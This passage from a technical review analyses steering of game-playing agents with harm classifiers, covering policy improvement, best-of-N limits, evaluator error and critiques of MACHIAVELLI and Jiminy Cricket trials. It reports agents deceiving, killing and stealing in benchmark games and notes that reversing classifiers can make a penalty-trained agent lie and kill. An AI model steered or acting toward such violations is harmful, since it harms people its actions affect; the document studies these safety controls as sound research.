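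If the base policy steals the key half the time and leaves it half the time, its expected harm is 1.25. Although the classifier labels both actions correctly, exponential reweighting by its labels with λ = 1 makes the agent leave the key 73% of the time and raises expected harm to 1.37. Reweighting instead by action values, here the negative of the expected total harm, makes it steal the key 62% of the time and reduces expected harm to 1.19. Immediate labels are safe to use when the choice has no effect on later harm, since the labels and the action values then rank the actions the same way.

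A score can also arrive too late to help. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) considers a value model whose estimates lag by one step, so its score for an action depends only on the steps before that action. Every candidate action then gets the same score, and exponential reweighting leaves the base policy unchanged. The score could still show that the previous action was a mistake, but only after the agent has taken it.

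### One step of policy improvement

Steering by the base policy's own action values is a form of *policy improvement*, a standard step in reinforcement learning. An action's *advantage* is its action value minus the average action value in that state under the base policy. The total gain from steering is the average advantage of the steered policy's choices in the states it reaches, summed over all steps. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) explains that a new policy therefore cannot be worse than the old one if the average advantage of its choices is at least zero in every state.

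Exponential reweighting meets this condition. As λ increases, the average action value in a state changes at a rate equal to the variance of the values across actions, which is never negative. Steering with exact action values therefore never lowers the expected return, however strong the steering is. The return here is whatever the values measure, so if they measure avoided harm, steering reduces harm but may also lose game points.

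This is only one step of improvement because the action values assume that the base policy makes all later choices. Suppose an agent can walk away with a guaranteed 1 point, or lie to get into a room with two chests. It gains 4 points if it picks one chest and loses 3 if it picks the other. The base policy lies half the time and picks either chest with equal probability, so the action value of lying is 0.5. Reweighting with λ = 1 cuts the probability of lying from 0.5 to 0.38. In the room, however, the same steering makes the agent pick the good chest 99.9% of the time, so lying is worth almost 4 points under the steered policy. The average return rises from 0.75 to 2.13, but it could have been much higher if the agent had lied more often.

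Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, study which value to use instead. The best policy under a KL penalty on the whole run needs a value that assumes steering will continue. If the environment is deterministic, this value can be calculated from the base policy's runs:

Q_soft(s, a) = (1/λ) · ln(average of exp(λ · total reward))

The average is over the ways the base policy might continue after taking action a in state s. In the example, lying has a soft value of 3.31, which raises its probability to 0.91 and the average return to 3.72. The formula would be wrong if chance rather than the agent decided which chest opened, because the value would be calculated as if steering could control luck. The formula therefore suits text generation, where the result of adding a word is certain, but is a poor fit for a robot whose grip may slip.

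The difference matters more on some tasks than on others. On a path-finding puzzle for language models, Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier method based on ordinary action values did about as well as their own. On grade-school mathematics problems, their method was more accurate and stayed closer to the base policy.

### Steering changes which states the agent visits

To choose a policy before running it, a designer needs to predict the gain. The exact gain depends on the states the steered policy will visit, which the designer doesn't know in advance. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* therefore uses a *surrogate*, an approximate objective that adds up the same advantages over the states the base policy visits instead.

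In the chest example, the surrogate overestimates the gain from steering. Reweighting by ordinary action values improves the choice between chests by 3.49 points. The surrogate weights that improvement by one half because the base policy enters the room in half of all runs, but the steered policy enters in only 38%. The surrogate therefore predicts a total gain of 1.81 points, while the actual gain is 1.38.

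Errors in a learned value model are more dangerous, since the guarantee above assumed exact values. Suppose a value model is accurate everywhere except in an armory that appears in 1% of the base policy's runs. Its average error on recorded runs will be small. But if it overrates the actions that lead to the armory, steering may send the agent there in 60% of runs, making the average error sixty times as large. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier methods learn values only from the base policy's own runs, so their accuracy isn't guaranteed on the runs that steering produces. Their method repeatedly collects new runs that start under the steered policy and retrains the value model on them. The base policy stays frozen, but the method requires running the steered agent before the value model's scores are reliable.

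Without new data, the safest approach is to stay near the base policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the standard result as

true return ≥ surrogate − C · (largest KL divergence in any state)

where C is a constant for the problem. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds with the KL divergence in either order. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a similar worst-case bound for a limit on the average KL divergence, which is easier to enforce. These bounds are for exact advantages, so an error in the critic comes on top.

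What counts as near depends on the number of steps. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL divergence over a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that the steered model writes. The same sum applies to an agent's run. If the divergence is 0.001 at every step, the total over 50 steps is 0.05. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that steering changes the probability of any event in the run, such as reaching the armory, by at most 16 percentage points. With λ = 1 in the guard example, the divergence is 0.34 in a single step. Fifty such steps add up to about 17, which is too large for the inequality to limit how much any probability changes.

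### Fairness over a whole run

Siddique and colleagues apply the one-step argument to fairness between several parties. They measure fairness with a *welfare function*, which sorts the parties' returns from lowest to highest and adds them with decreasing weights, so a point counts most when it goes to the party with the least. With two parties and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 (chosen here for illustration), returns of (10, 2) have a welfare of 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 10 = 4.

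In the paper's main example, one step remains and the agent can give a point to either party. If the rewards so far are (10, 2), giving the point to the first party leads to (11, 2), with a welfare of 4.25. Giving it to the second leads to (10, 3), with a welfare of 4.75. If the rewards so far are (2, 10), giving the point to the first party is better. The state of the game can be the same in both cases, so the critic also receives the running totals, R.

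With R as part of the state, the reward for each step becomes the increase in welfare that it causes:

step reward = φ(R + r) − φ(R)

Here φ is the welfare function and r is the list of rewards that the parties receive at that step. When the increases are added up over a run, everything cancels except the final welfare minus the starting welfare. This turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, and the usual action values exist. The base policy ignores the running totals, so its recorded runs can be reused for training once someone has added the totals to them. The steered policy is again an exponential reweighting:

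π(a | s, R) ∝ P_base(a | s) · exp(λ · Q_welfare(s, R, a))

Siddique and colleagues describe this as one step of policy improvement and prove that it is the best solution to the surrogate problem for a given average KL divergence. The proof uses the same λ in every state. The policy they run differs slightly because it standardizes the critic's scores, which amounts to using a different λ in each state.

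A larger problem is that Siddique and colleagues treat two different goals as the same. They set out to maximize the *welfare of the expected return*, which averages each party's return over many runs and then applies the welfare function. They reject *expected welfare*, which applies the function to each run and then averages the results, arguing that it can't ensure fairness. But their equivalence theorem proves that the step rewards add up to expected welfare.

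The welfare of the expected return and the expected welfare can be very different. Suppose a policy produces returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) with equal probability. Its expected return is (5, 5), which has a welfare of 5, but each run has a welfare of 2.5, so its expected welfare is 2.5. A second policy that always produces (4, 4) scores 4 on both measures. The first policy therefore scores higher on the stated goal, while the second scores higher on the step rewards. Switching from the first to the second raises expected welfare by 1.5 and lowers the welfare of the expected return by 1, although the paper's central identity requires the two changes to be equal.

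The theory is still useful for expected welfare. For a welfare function of this kind, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expected return, so raising expected welfare raises a lower bound on the stated goal. The two measures are equal if every run has the same returns, or if the same party is always worst off. The difference matters most when chance determines which party is worst off in each run.

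The running totals, too, are useful for expected welfare rather than for the stated goal. Suppose the histories (10, 2) and (2, 10) are equally likely and one point is left to give. An agent that always gives it to the poorer party has an expected return of (6.5, 6.5). An agent that ignores history and tosses a coin has the same expected return, so it does equally well under the stated goal, but its expected welfare is lower, at 4.5 compared with 4.75.

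Expected welfare may be the better goal in some of the settings that Siddique and colleagues have in mind. One of their test environments involves two endangered species, and a policy that wipes out one or the other at random is hardly fair to either. Fairness on average makes more sense if the same parties meet every day and each run is one day. Siddique and colleagues calculate welfare from average returns in their experiments, so any improvement there is evidence about the stated goal that the theorem doesn't provide.

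### Actions the base policy never takes

Exponential reweighting multiplies base probabilities by positive numbers, so however large λ is, it cannot introduce an action that the base policy never takes or completely rule out one that it does take. Siddique and colleagues call this *support preservation*. It protects against strange actions, but it also prevents steering from adding a missing skill unless some candidates come from outside the base policy, as in DREAMSTEER.

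Very small probabilities cause nearly the same difficulty. For an action's probability to rise from p to one half, λ times its score lead over the alternatives must reach ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1%. In the glove-box scene from "Machine of Death", leaving the gun alone would need this product to reach 20.

Best-of-N selection has a stricter limit, because it can multiply the probability of an action by at most N. Its distance from the base policy is also limited:

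KL(best of N ‖ P_base) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The limit is 0.64 for four draws, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper limit on the distance, though many papers had used it as the exact value. With two equally likely outcomes, the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as draws are added. The formula is close to exact when each possible output is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice, as with long texts. It is less accurate for short lists of actions. In the guard example, the best of four is at a distance of 0.47, and the distance cannot exceed 2.30 however many draws are made. Anyone comparing steering methods at equal distance in a text game should therefore calculate the distance directly.

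### Coverage and evaluator error

Even if an action is in the base policy's support, steering may not help if the feedback model scores that action unreliably. Feedback models usually learn from examples of what the base policy does, so they are most accurate on common actions. Suppose a model scores actions from 0 to 1 and is exactly right except about one action, which it misjudges by 0.5. If the base policy takes that action 1% of the time, the model's mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.05. Despite this low average error, steering might promote the misjudged action.

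Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general limit. They define the *coverage coefficient* C of a target policy as the average of the ratio between its probabilities and the base policy's, over the outputs that the target policy produces. If the target always takes one action, C is one divided by the base probability of that action. Huang and colleagues prove that for any steering method there are cases in which the expected true reward falls short of the target's by at least

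(1/4) · √(C · ε²)

where ε² is the feedback model's mean squared error under the base policy. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation can't remove it, because the problem is a lack of information. The result covers a single choice, which could be one action or one complete run.

Best-of-N selection faces a second difficulty. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

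C/N + √N · ε

The first term falls as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good candidate. The second term rises because they are also more likely to include a candidate whose score is far too high. Beyond some number of draws, performance gets worse. Huang and colleagues show that even with the ideal N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the general limit is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also warns about large N, and experiments with faulty feedback have measured the decline.

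Best-of-N selection has a better guarantee when the list of actions is short. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen N, it matches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor if the ratio between the target's and the base policy's probabilities is never very large. When the target is a single action to which the base policy gives probability p, the largest ratio and the average ratio are both 1/p. Best-of-N selection is then close to the best possible method, provided the designer can find the right N.

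Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative that replaces the exponential with a straight line:

π(a) = P_base(a) · max(0, (s(a) − t)/β)

Here t is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how cautious the method is. Actions that score below t get zero probability. The weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially, so one badly overestimated action has less influence. With the right β, this method matches the general limit up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples can't push its performance below a guaranteed level. But choosing the right β requires knowing the coverage and the feedback model's error, which a designer can usually only estimate.

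In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N selection. They measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen output is better than one drawn from the base policy, and measure the feedback model's error by how often it ranks two outputs wrongly. On these measures, best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still does damage, so they suggest drawing N candidates and choosing at random from the top N/M, which, for a fixed M, keeps the method from becoming greedier as N increases. With N = 100 and M = 10, the agent would pick one of the ten highest-scoring candidates.

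The two papers don't contradict each other, because one measures win rate and the other measures expected reward. A win rate counts a slightly worse output and a disastrous one as the same loss. That may suit chat answers that people compare in pairs, but an agent that chooses well 99 times out of 100 and kills someone the other time would still have a high win rate. Expected reward is more relevant for steering away from harm, so Huang and colleagues' less favorable results apply.

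### Small errors over many steps

When an agent steers at every step, the feedback model's errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that writes strings of the letters a, b and c and must avoid c. The correct scores would make a and b equally likely. If the value model overrates every string ending in a by 10%, the program writes the letter a 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, it writes about 210 a's on average instead of 200, an excess of nearly one standard deviation. In general, the distance from the correct distribution grows with the error multiplied by the square root of the number of steps, until the two distributions barely overlap.

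Steering only once, by choosing among complete runs, would avoid this accumulation but needs far more samples. Even if the target policy at most doubles the probability of any action at each step, it can make a 20-step run 2^20 (about a million) times more likely. Finding such a run by sampling complete runs could take about a million attempts, while scoring each step needs only a few candidates at a time.

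Rohatgi and colleagues' method sometimes erases the latest step, with a probability that depends on the scores, so that later information can correct an earlier mistake. They prove that, for a broad class of errors in the value model, accuracy then no longer gets worse with length. An agent can also undo steps in a simulator or a game that allows saving. A robot can't take back a movement, so it has to rely on accurate scores or on staying close to its base policy.

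## Text-game trials of steering away from harmful choices

In a paper published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Mujtaba and colleagues tested whether harm classifiers can steer game-playing agents trained only to score points. Mixing the classifiers' probabilities equally with the agents' cut ethical violations by 62 points, on a scale where an agent that picks actions at random scores 100. But in runs reported in the appendix, violations still fell by about 52 points when the classifiers steered the same agents *towards* violations at similar strengths.

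### The games and their labels

Pan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 from choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. The scenes have three kinds of labels. *Ethical violations* cover thirteen types of act, including killing, stealing, deception and breaking promises. *Power-seeking* measures the character's physical impact, money, social influence and effect on other people's well-being. *Disutility* counts the scenes in which the character leaves others worse off.

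Mujtaba and colleagues show two choices from a scene in which the character stands over a man with a wound in his side. Snapping the man's neck is labeled 1 for killing and 1 for physical harm. Taking his water and supplies but leaving him alive is labeled 0 for killing and 0.3 for physical harm.

These labels describe the next scene. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that the next scene's annotations can serve as labels for the choice, because the same choice in the same scene always leads to the same next scene.

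Some attributes overlap by definition. Every killing also counts as physical harm, while "intending harm" applies only if the harm hasn't happened yet.

Mujtaba and colleagues kept the ten most common types of violation. Their ten test games include *Battlemage*, *Avatar of the Wolf* and *A Midsummer Night's Choice*. To save training time, they left out two games with more than 2,000 scenes. They also dropped any game that lacked one of the ten violation types, and chose the games that gave the broadest coverage. This selection favors games with plenty of wrongdoing, which makes effects easier to measure, but the results may not carry over to games where violations are rarer.

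### The agents and the runs

Each agent trained for 50,000 steps in the game it later played in the test. The classifiers, fine-tuned copies of ModernBERT (a language model suited to classifying text), trained only on other games.

In the main trial, a steered agent targeted one attribute at a time, using the mixture rule with steering strength α. Every agent played ten runs. Points are given as a percentage of those available in the game, and violations are scaled so that the random agent's average over 1,000 runs is 100. Both measures are totals for a whole run, so an agent that passes through more scenes has more chances to earn points and commit violations.

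An *oracle* agent uses the true labels to avoid the target attribute, which shows how much a perfect classifier could achieve. The table gives the results at each strength. The deception and killing columns each cover agents that targeted that attribute, while the first two columns average over agents with different targets.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
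| Unsteered | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| α = 0.4 | 16.7 | 102 | 84 | 90 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 | 78 | 99 |
| α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 71 | 74 |
| α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 30 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training had put the agents 17.7 points ahead of random play, and steering at the lowest strength, α = 0.2, removes 10.5 points of that lead. At α = 1.0 the lead is gone, as expected, because the classifiers contain no information about points.

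The killing scores fall unevenly, rising from 90 at α = 0.4 to 101 at α = 0.5. Killings are rare and ten runs per game is a small sample, so a ten-point difference between two scores could easily be due to chance.

Even with the oracle, violations don't fall to zero, because some scenes offer only choices that involve a violation, and an agent that looks only one scene ahead can end up in them.

At α = 0.2, the steered agent deceives less than a random player and scores 60% more points. Steering mixes the unsteered agent and the classifier at every step, but an operator could reduce violations about as much per point lost by picking one of them at random to play each whole game. With a 41% chance of picking the unsteered agent, the average score would be 19.2 points, the same as at α = 0.2. Deception would be 96, compared with 92 under steering, and killing would be 96, compared with 104.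 The average for all ten violation types would be 108, compared with 102 under steering. At α = 0.8, a random choice with the same average score would give 74, compared with 79 under steering.

### Steering in both directions

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the sign on the classifiers, so that the same mixture made violations more likely. They present this as evidence that an operator can steer the agent either toward or away from violations. The reversal also serves as a control, because mixing in any second distribution disturbs the agent, whatever that distribution favors.

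At α = 0.2, total violations were 106.0 when the classifiers steered away from violations and 107.8 when they steered towards them, compared with 162 for the unsteered agent. Points were 19.2 and 19.3, respectively. Total violations are an imprecise measure here because each agent targets only one type, but the targeted scores show a similar pattern. Deception was 92 in one direction and 111 in the other, both well below the unsteered 142.

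Steering against a violation and steering towards it had clearly different effects at α = 0.8, where deception was 71 when steered against and 159 when steered towards. Even then, agents steered towards a violation committed less of it than the unsteered agent for seven of the ten types. Unfairness was the extreme case, falling from 172 to 103 when the classifier steered against it and to 102 when the classifier steered towards it.

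Averaging the targeted scores over all ten types makes the pattern easier to see. The unsteered average is 164.

| Strength | Steering away | Steering towards | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102 | 115 | 108 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 125 | 109 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 135 | 111 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 79 | 139 | 109 | 60 |

The gap between the two directions grows steadily with steering strength, as one would expect if the classifiers are useful. The midpoint, however, drops from 164 to 108 at the lowest strength in the trial and then hardly changes.

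Half the gap is a reasonable estimate of the classifiers' own contribution, assuming they steer about equally strongly in both directions. By this estimate, they account for about 7 of the 62 points by which the targeted violations fell at α = 0.2, and about 30 of 85 at α = 0.8. The rest of the reduction did not depend on the direction of steering.

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that steering the points-trained agent towards violations had little effect because the agent already committed so many, and because false positives may have skewed the results. A high starting level could explain why violations didn't rise much, but not why they fell.

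### Where the first drop could come from

One possible cause is that interruptions add up. At α = 0.2, the classifier in effect makes one decision in five, so the chance that the trained agent makes ten decisions in a row is only 11%. An agent that has learned one good route through a game may do badly once something takes it off that route, and it may also miss the violations on that route. This probably explains some of the lost points. It's a less convincing explanation for the drop in violations, because the trained agent still makes four decisions out of five. If each decision contributed to the total independently, and the classifier's decisions were no better than random, total violations would be about 150 rather than 106.

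Another possible cause is a change in how the agent picks its actions. The steered agent samples from the probabilities that the mixture rule produces. Mujtaba and colleagues don't state whether the unsteered agent also samples or always takes the action with the highest value. If it always takes the top action, the comparison changes both the steering and the way actions are picked.

The size of this effect would depend on how far apart the action values are. If they are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, softmax with a scale of 1 gives the top action a probability of 0.51. Compared with always taking the top action, sampling would change about half of the agent's decisions in scenes like this, even without a classifier.

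With the original network, He and colleagues sampled from softmax in both training and testing, so it is plausible that the steering trial did the same. However, they set the softmax scale for each game from an estimate of the range of its action values. The formula in the steering trial has no such scale, so in a game where the action values lie close together, softmax would make a well-trained agent play almost at random.

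A switch from taking the top action to sampling would fit the flat midpoint, since the switch happens in full as soon as the mixture is used and doesn't grow with α. It would also fit the results for the artificial-conscience agents, which were trained with a penalty for harmful choices. Without steering, those agents scored 27.7 points and 106 for total violations. Steering them away from violations at α = 0.2 cut their points to 18.3 but left violations nearly unchanged, at 104. The two sets of agents differ by 56 in total violations without steering and by 2 at α = 0.2, although the trained agents supposedly still make most of the decisions at that strength.

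Loops may also play a part. An agent that always takes its top action will make the same choice each time it returns to the same passage, so in a deterministic game it could repeat the same series of scenes and add violations each time. Sampling would break the loop whichever way the agent is steered. Mujtaba and colleagues say their trajectory viewer helps detect loops between scenes, but they don't report how often loops occurred.

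The spread of the scores suggests that something unusual happened in at least one game. For trespassing, the unsteered agents averaged 197 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 325. Scores can't be negative, so at least one must have been 680 or more. At α = 0.5, the average was 93 and the standard deviation only 22. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in how closely games tie points to unethical acts, which is also possible.

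Two sets of runs that the trial does not report would help separate these explanations. In one, the unsteered agents would sample from their own softmax probabilities at α = 0. If violations were already near 108, the classifiers would not be responsible for the first drop. In the other, a uniform distribution would replace the classifier at α = 0.2, to show how much an uninformative second model reduces violations. Without these runs, the headline reduction of 62 points is much better evidence that disturbing a trained agent reduces violations than that the classifiers detect harm. The gap between the two directions is still solid evidence that the classifiers can steer the agents.

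### What the significance tests compare

Mujtaba and colleagues tested whether the reductions at α = 0.5 and 1.0 were statistically significant across the ten games. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test where the scores were not normally distributed. This test ranks the differences between paired scores, which limits the influence of a single extreme game. Most reductions were significant at the 5% level, but those for money, stealing, spying and trespassing were not.

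These tests compare steered agents with unsteered ones, so they can't separate the classifiers' effect from whatever lowered violations both when steering away from them and when steering towards them. For example, the reduction in unfairness passes these tests, even though steering towards unfairness also cut it from 172 to between 102 and 113. Comparing steering away with steering towards, game by game, would be more informative.

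The published averages allow a rough version of that test. At α = 0.2, nine of the ten targeted scores were lower when the classifier steered away from the violation than when it steered towards it. If direction made no difference, nine or more would be lower about 1% of the time. This calculation wrongly treats the ten types as independent, but it supports the view that steering direction has an effect even at the lowest strength.

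The paper reports conflicting figures for physical harm. They are 85 at α = 0.5 and 62 at α = 1.0 in the main results, but 104 and 91 in the table of significance tests. The main results fit better with the figures at neighboring strengths (90 at α = 0.4, 82 at 0.6 and 75 at 0.8), so the error is probably in the significance table. This leaves the test result for physical harm in doubt.

### Why imprecise classifiers can still steer

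On paper the classifiers look both very good and very bad. Their average *recall* is 90%, meaning that they flag nine out of ten choices that really have the attribute. Their average F1 score is only 24%. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged choices that really have the attribute:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Mujtaba and colleagues don't list precision, but it can be calculated from recall and F1. The killing classifier has a recall of 94.2% and an F1 of 20.3%, so its precision is about 11%. The unfairness classifier has a recall of 66.7% and an F1 of 2.6%, so its precision is about 1%.

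This is because violations are rare. Together with the killing classifier's accuracy of 92.5%, these figures imply that about one choice in a hundred involves a killing. Out of 10,000 choices, that classifier would correctly flag about 95 of 101 killings and wrongly flag about 740 other choices. The unfairness classifier would correctly flag 44 of 66 unfair choices and wrongly flag nearly 3,300 others.

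A veto based on such classifiers would ban many harmless choices. The mixture rule in this trial has no cut-off, and only the differences between the classifier's outputs for the choices in a scene affect the steering. Suppose that in the scene with the wounded man, the killing classifier gives a raw output of 4 for snapping his neck and 1 for taking his supplies. These correspond to estimated probabilities of 98% and 73%, so a 50% cut-off would flag both choices, including the theft by mistake. Softmax with the sign reversed gives the neck-snapping 5% and the theft 95%. Outputs of −1 and −4 would produce the same steering, although a cut-off would flag neither choice.

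Conversely, a classifier can look accurate overall and still rank the choices within a scene poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem in a language model judge that scored chatbot answers. Across 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27, because most of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others.

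Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. This was partly because the judge used only about twenty different scores and gave two thirds of the pairs the same score. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking the judge to compare the two directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

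A harm classifier for games could easily have the same weakness. All the choices in a scene share the same passage, so a classifier may learn that battle scenes are violent without learning which choice kills someone. Recognizing the scene would raise its recall, accuracy and F1 but wouldn't help an agent choose an action.

The runs at α = 1.0 measure ranking more directly because the classifier alone chooses the action. Landesberg's *recovery* measure is easy to apply here. It is the classifier's reduction from random play divided by the oracle's.

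| Target | Recall | Precision | Score at α = 1.0 | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending harm | 92% | 12% | 47 | 29 | 75% |
| Killing | 94% | 11% | 50 | 30 | 71% |
| Deception | 85% | 29% | 65 | 34 | 54% |
| Stealing | 98% | 6% | 71 | 43 | 50% |
| Money | 89% | 30% | 92 | 39 | 14% |
| Unfairness | 67% | 1% | 90 | 23 | 13% |

Precision is a poor predictor of how well a classifier steers the agent. The killing classifier is wrong about nearly nine in ten of the choices it flags, yet it achieves 71% of the possible reduction, while the money classifier achieves only 14% despite being almost three times as precise. Money may be a special case, because its score adds up amounts while the classifier predicts only whether money is involved, and so doesn't distinguish small amounts from large ones. The reduction also depends on how confident the classifier is. The agent samples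 from the softmax probabilities, so if a classifier ranks two choices correctly but gives them nearly equal outputs, the agent will still pick the worse one almost half the time.

Low recall on harmful choices is presumably worse than low precision, so Mujtaba and colleagues favored recall. They argue that false positives pose less risk in these games because they make the agents more cautious. That may be true for violations, but false positives can still lower the agent's score. Only one choice in a hundred involves killing, so most scenes contain no such choice. In those scenes, the differences between the classifier's outputs for killing are noise, but at α = 0.5 half of the agent's decisions still follow them.

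A simple change would be to apply the mixture only in scenes where the classifier flags at least one choice. For killing, the classifier flags about 8% of choices, so the agent could play most scenes as it had learned to. The change would help much less for unfairness, where the classifier flags a third of choices.

### Related attributes and double targets

Lowering one kind of violation can raise or lower others. Mujtaba and colleagues calculated rank correlations between attribute scores for their steered and oracle agents. Power-seeking tends to rise and fall with killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and stealing. Power-seeking and killing both tend to move in the opposite direction to deception and spying. The negative correlation between killing and deception is stronger when the agents steer towards violations than when they steer away. An attribute's frequency doesn't seem to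 affect how strongly it correlates with others.

The size of these side effects is easier to judge from total violations. At α = 1.0, the classifiers cut their own targets by an average of 32% compared with random play. Each target is on average about a tenth of all violations, so this cut alone would lower the total by roughly 3 points. The actual total was 5 points below random play, so effects on other types would account for only about 2 points.

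The oracles reduced the wrongdoing they targeted by 66%. That alone would lower the total by about 7 points, but the total fell by 18, so avoiding one kind of wrongdoing does tend to reduce other kinds. The classifiers achieved little of this additional reduction. The total varied by target, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so for some targets it was probably no lower than under random play.

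Mujtaba and colleagues also steered on pairs of attributes drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm, with equal weights and α = 0.5. Steering against deception and physical harm together reduced each less than steering against it alone did. This may be because the games force a choice between lying and fighting.

With both targets at once, the oracle reached 33 for deception and 49 for physical harm, nearly as good as the 34 and 43 it reached with one target at a time. This suggests that a choice avoiding both is available most of the time. The more likely cause is that averaging the two classifiers dilutes the influence of each.

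Steering in opposite directions on two attributes shows the effect of the correlations between them. Non-physical harm was 89 when the agents steered against both physical and non-physical harm, but 107 when they steered against non-physical harm and towards physical harm, so steering towards physical harm cancelled the benefit. Deception was 90 whether the agents steered towards physical harm or away from it. This is a little surprising, since the negative correlation between deception and physical harm would predict less deception in the more violent agents, but noise would hide a difference of a few points.

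### Reversing earlier training

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the artificial-conscience agents towards violations, which tests whether steering can undo training. They argued that an operator may sometimes need to reverse an alignment target that turns out to be wrong.

At α = 0.8, deception rose from 98 to 162, above the 142 for agents trained only for points. Killing rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for those agents. Other attributes moved less. Trespassing rose only from 102 to 116, compared with 197 for the points-trained agents, and unfairness fell from 121 to 108 even though the classifier was steering towards it.

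This doesn't restore the agent that would have existed without the penalty. The reversed agents commit the violations but don't get the points that the violations were supposed to earn. They scored 14.6 points, while the points-trained agents scored 29.7.

At that strength, too, the classifier determines about four in five decisions, so the earlier training has little influence to reverse. Steering the points-trained agents towards deception at α = 0.8 gave 159 for deception, and their average over all targets was 14.4 points, almost the same as for the artificial-conscience agents. A better test of reversal would use a low strength, where the trained agent still makes most decisions. At α = 0.2, deception in the artificial-conscience agents rose to 116 and killing stayed at 102.

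The distinction matters less for misuse. Someone who can change the action probabilities can use classifiers that were not trained on the game to make an agent with a trained-in penalty lie and kill as often as one without it. The agent will score poorly, but someone who wants the violations may not care.

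## Comparisons with retraining

In the MACHIAVELLI games, agents trained with a harm penalty committed about as many violations as lightly steered agents but scored 44% more points. In simulated fairness problems, steering sometimes did better than training for fairness, but it left the worst-off party with almost nothing in two of the three domains.

### A conscience during training

The training-time approach is older. In 2021, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* tested it on 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. Annotators spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and gave each morally relevant event a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, stealing as 2 and lying as 1. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees for the harm it does to others in a run.

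In the agent, CALM, a language model proposes commands and a network of the type He and colleagues designed chooses among them. The "conscience" is a second language model that reads only the command, rewritten in the first person ("I take the lamp"), so its score can't reflect who owns the lamp. If the score passes a threshold, the rule subtracts 10 from the command's action value. At the chosen threshold, the model wrongly flags about 10% of harmless commands. Agents tend to get stuck early in these games, so each method started from five different points in every game, for a total of 125 experiments per method.

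| Agent | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM, action-value penalty from the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM, action-value penalty from the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| CALM, reward penalty from the classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CALM, reward penalty from the true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier's penalty reduced immorality by 39% and barely changed how much of the games the agents completed. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction. The paper's text also gives a 64% reduction, with improvement in 23 games, but its tables show 39% and 22 games.

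No agent completed more than about 4% of the games on average, so moral behavior could lose an agent more points over a whole game than it did here. In the expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

A conscience could also lower the harm score just by making the agent do less. The paper tests this by cutting runs short after various numbers of actions. At every length, the agent with the conscience did less harm than the ordinary agent did when stopped early, so inactivity doesn't explain the result.

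The last two rows of the table show a more common method, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action during training. It did worse, but the two penalties differ so much in size that the experiment can't show which method is better at equal strength. At a softmax scale of 1, lowering an action value by 0.5 cuts the odds of the action by about 40%, while lowering it by 10 practically removes the action. One advantage of a reward penalty is that the agent can learn to avoid actions that lead to harm later.

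Another variation replaced the moral classifier with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is. This model was worse at telling immoral commands from harmless ones, and the immorality score rose from 1.90 to 2.44. But the agents committed fewer of the gravest acts (degree 3), for which the score fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Comparing feedback models only by their total scores can miss this kind of difference.

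All of these scores come from the last 50 runs of training, with the penalty still in place, so they don't show how the agents would behave if someone took it away.

### Trained and steered agents in MACHIAVELLI

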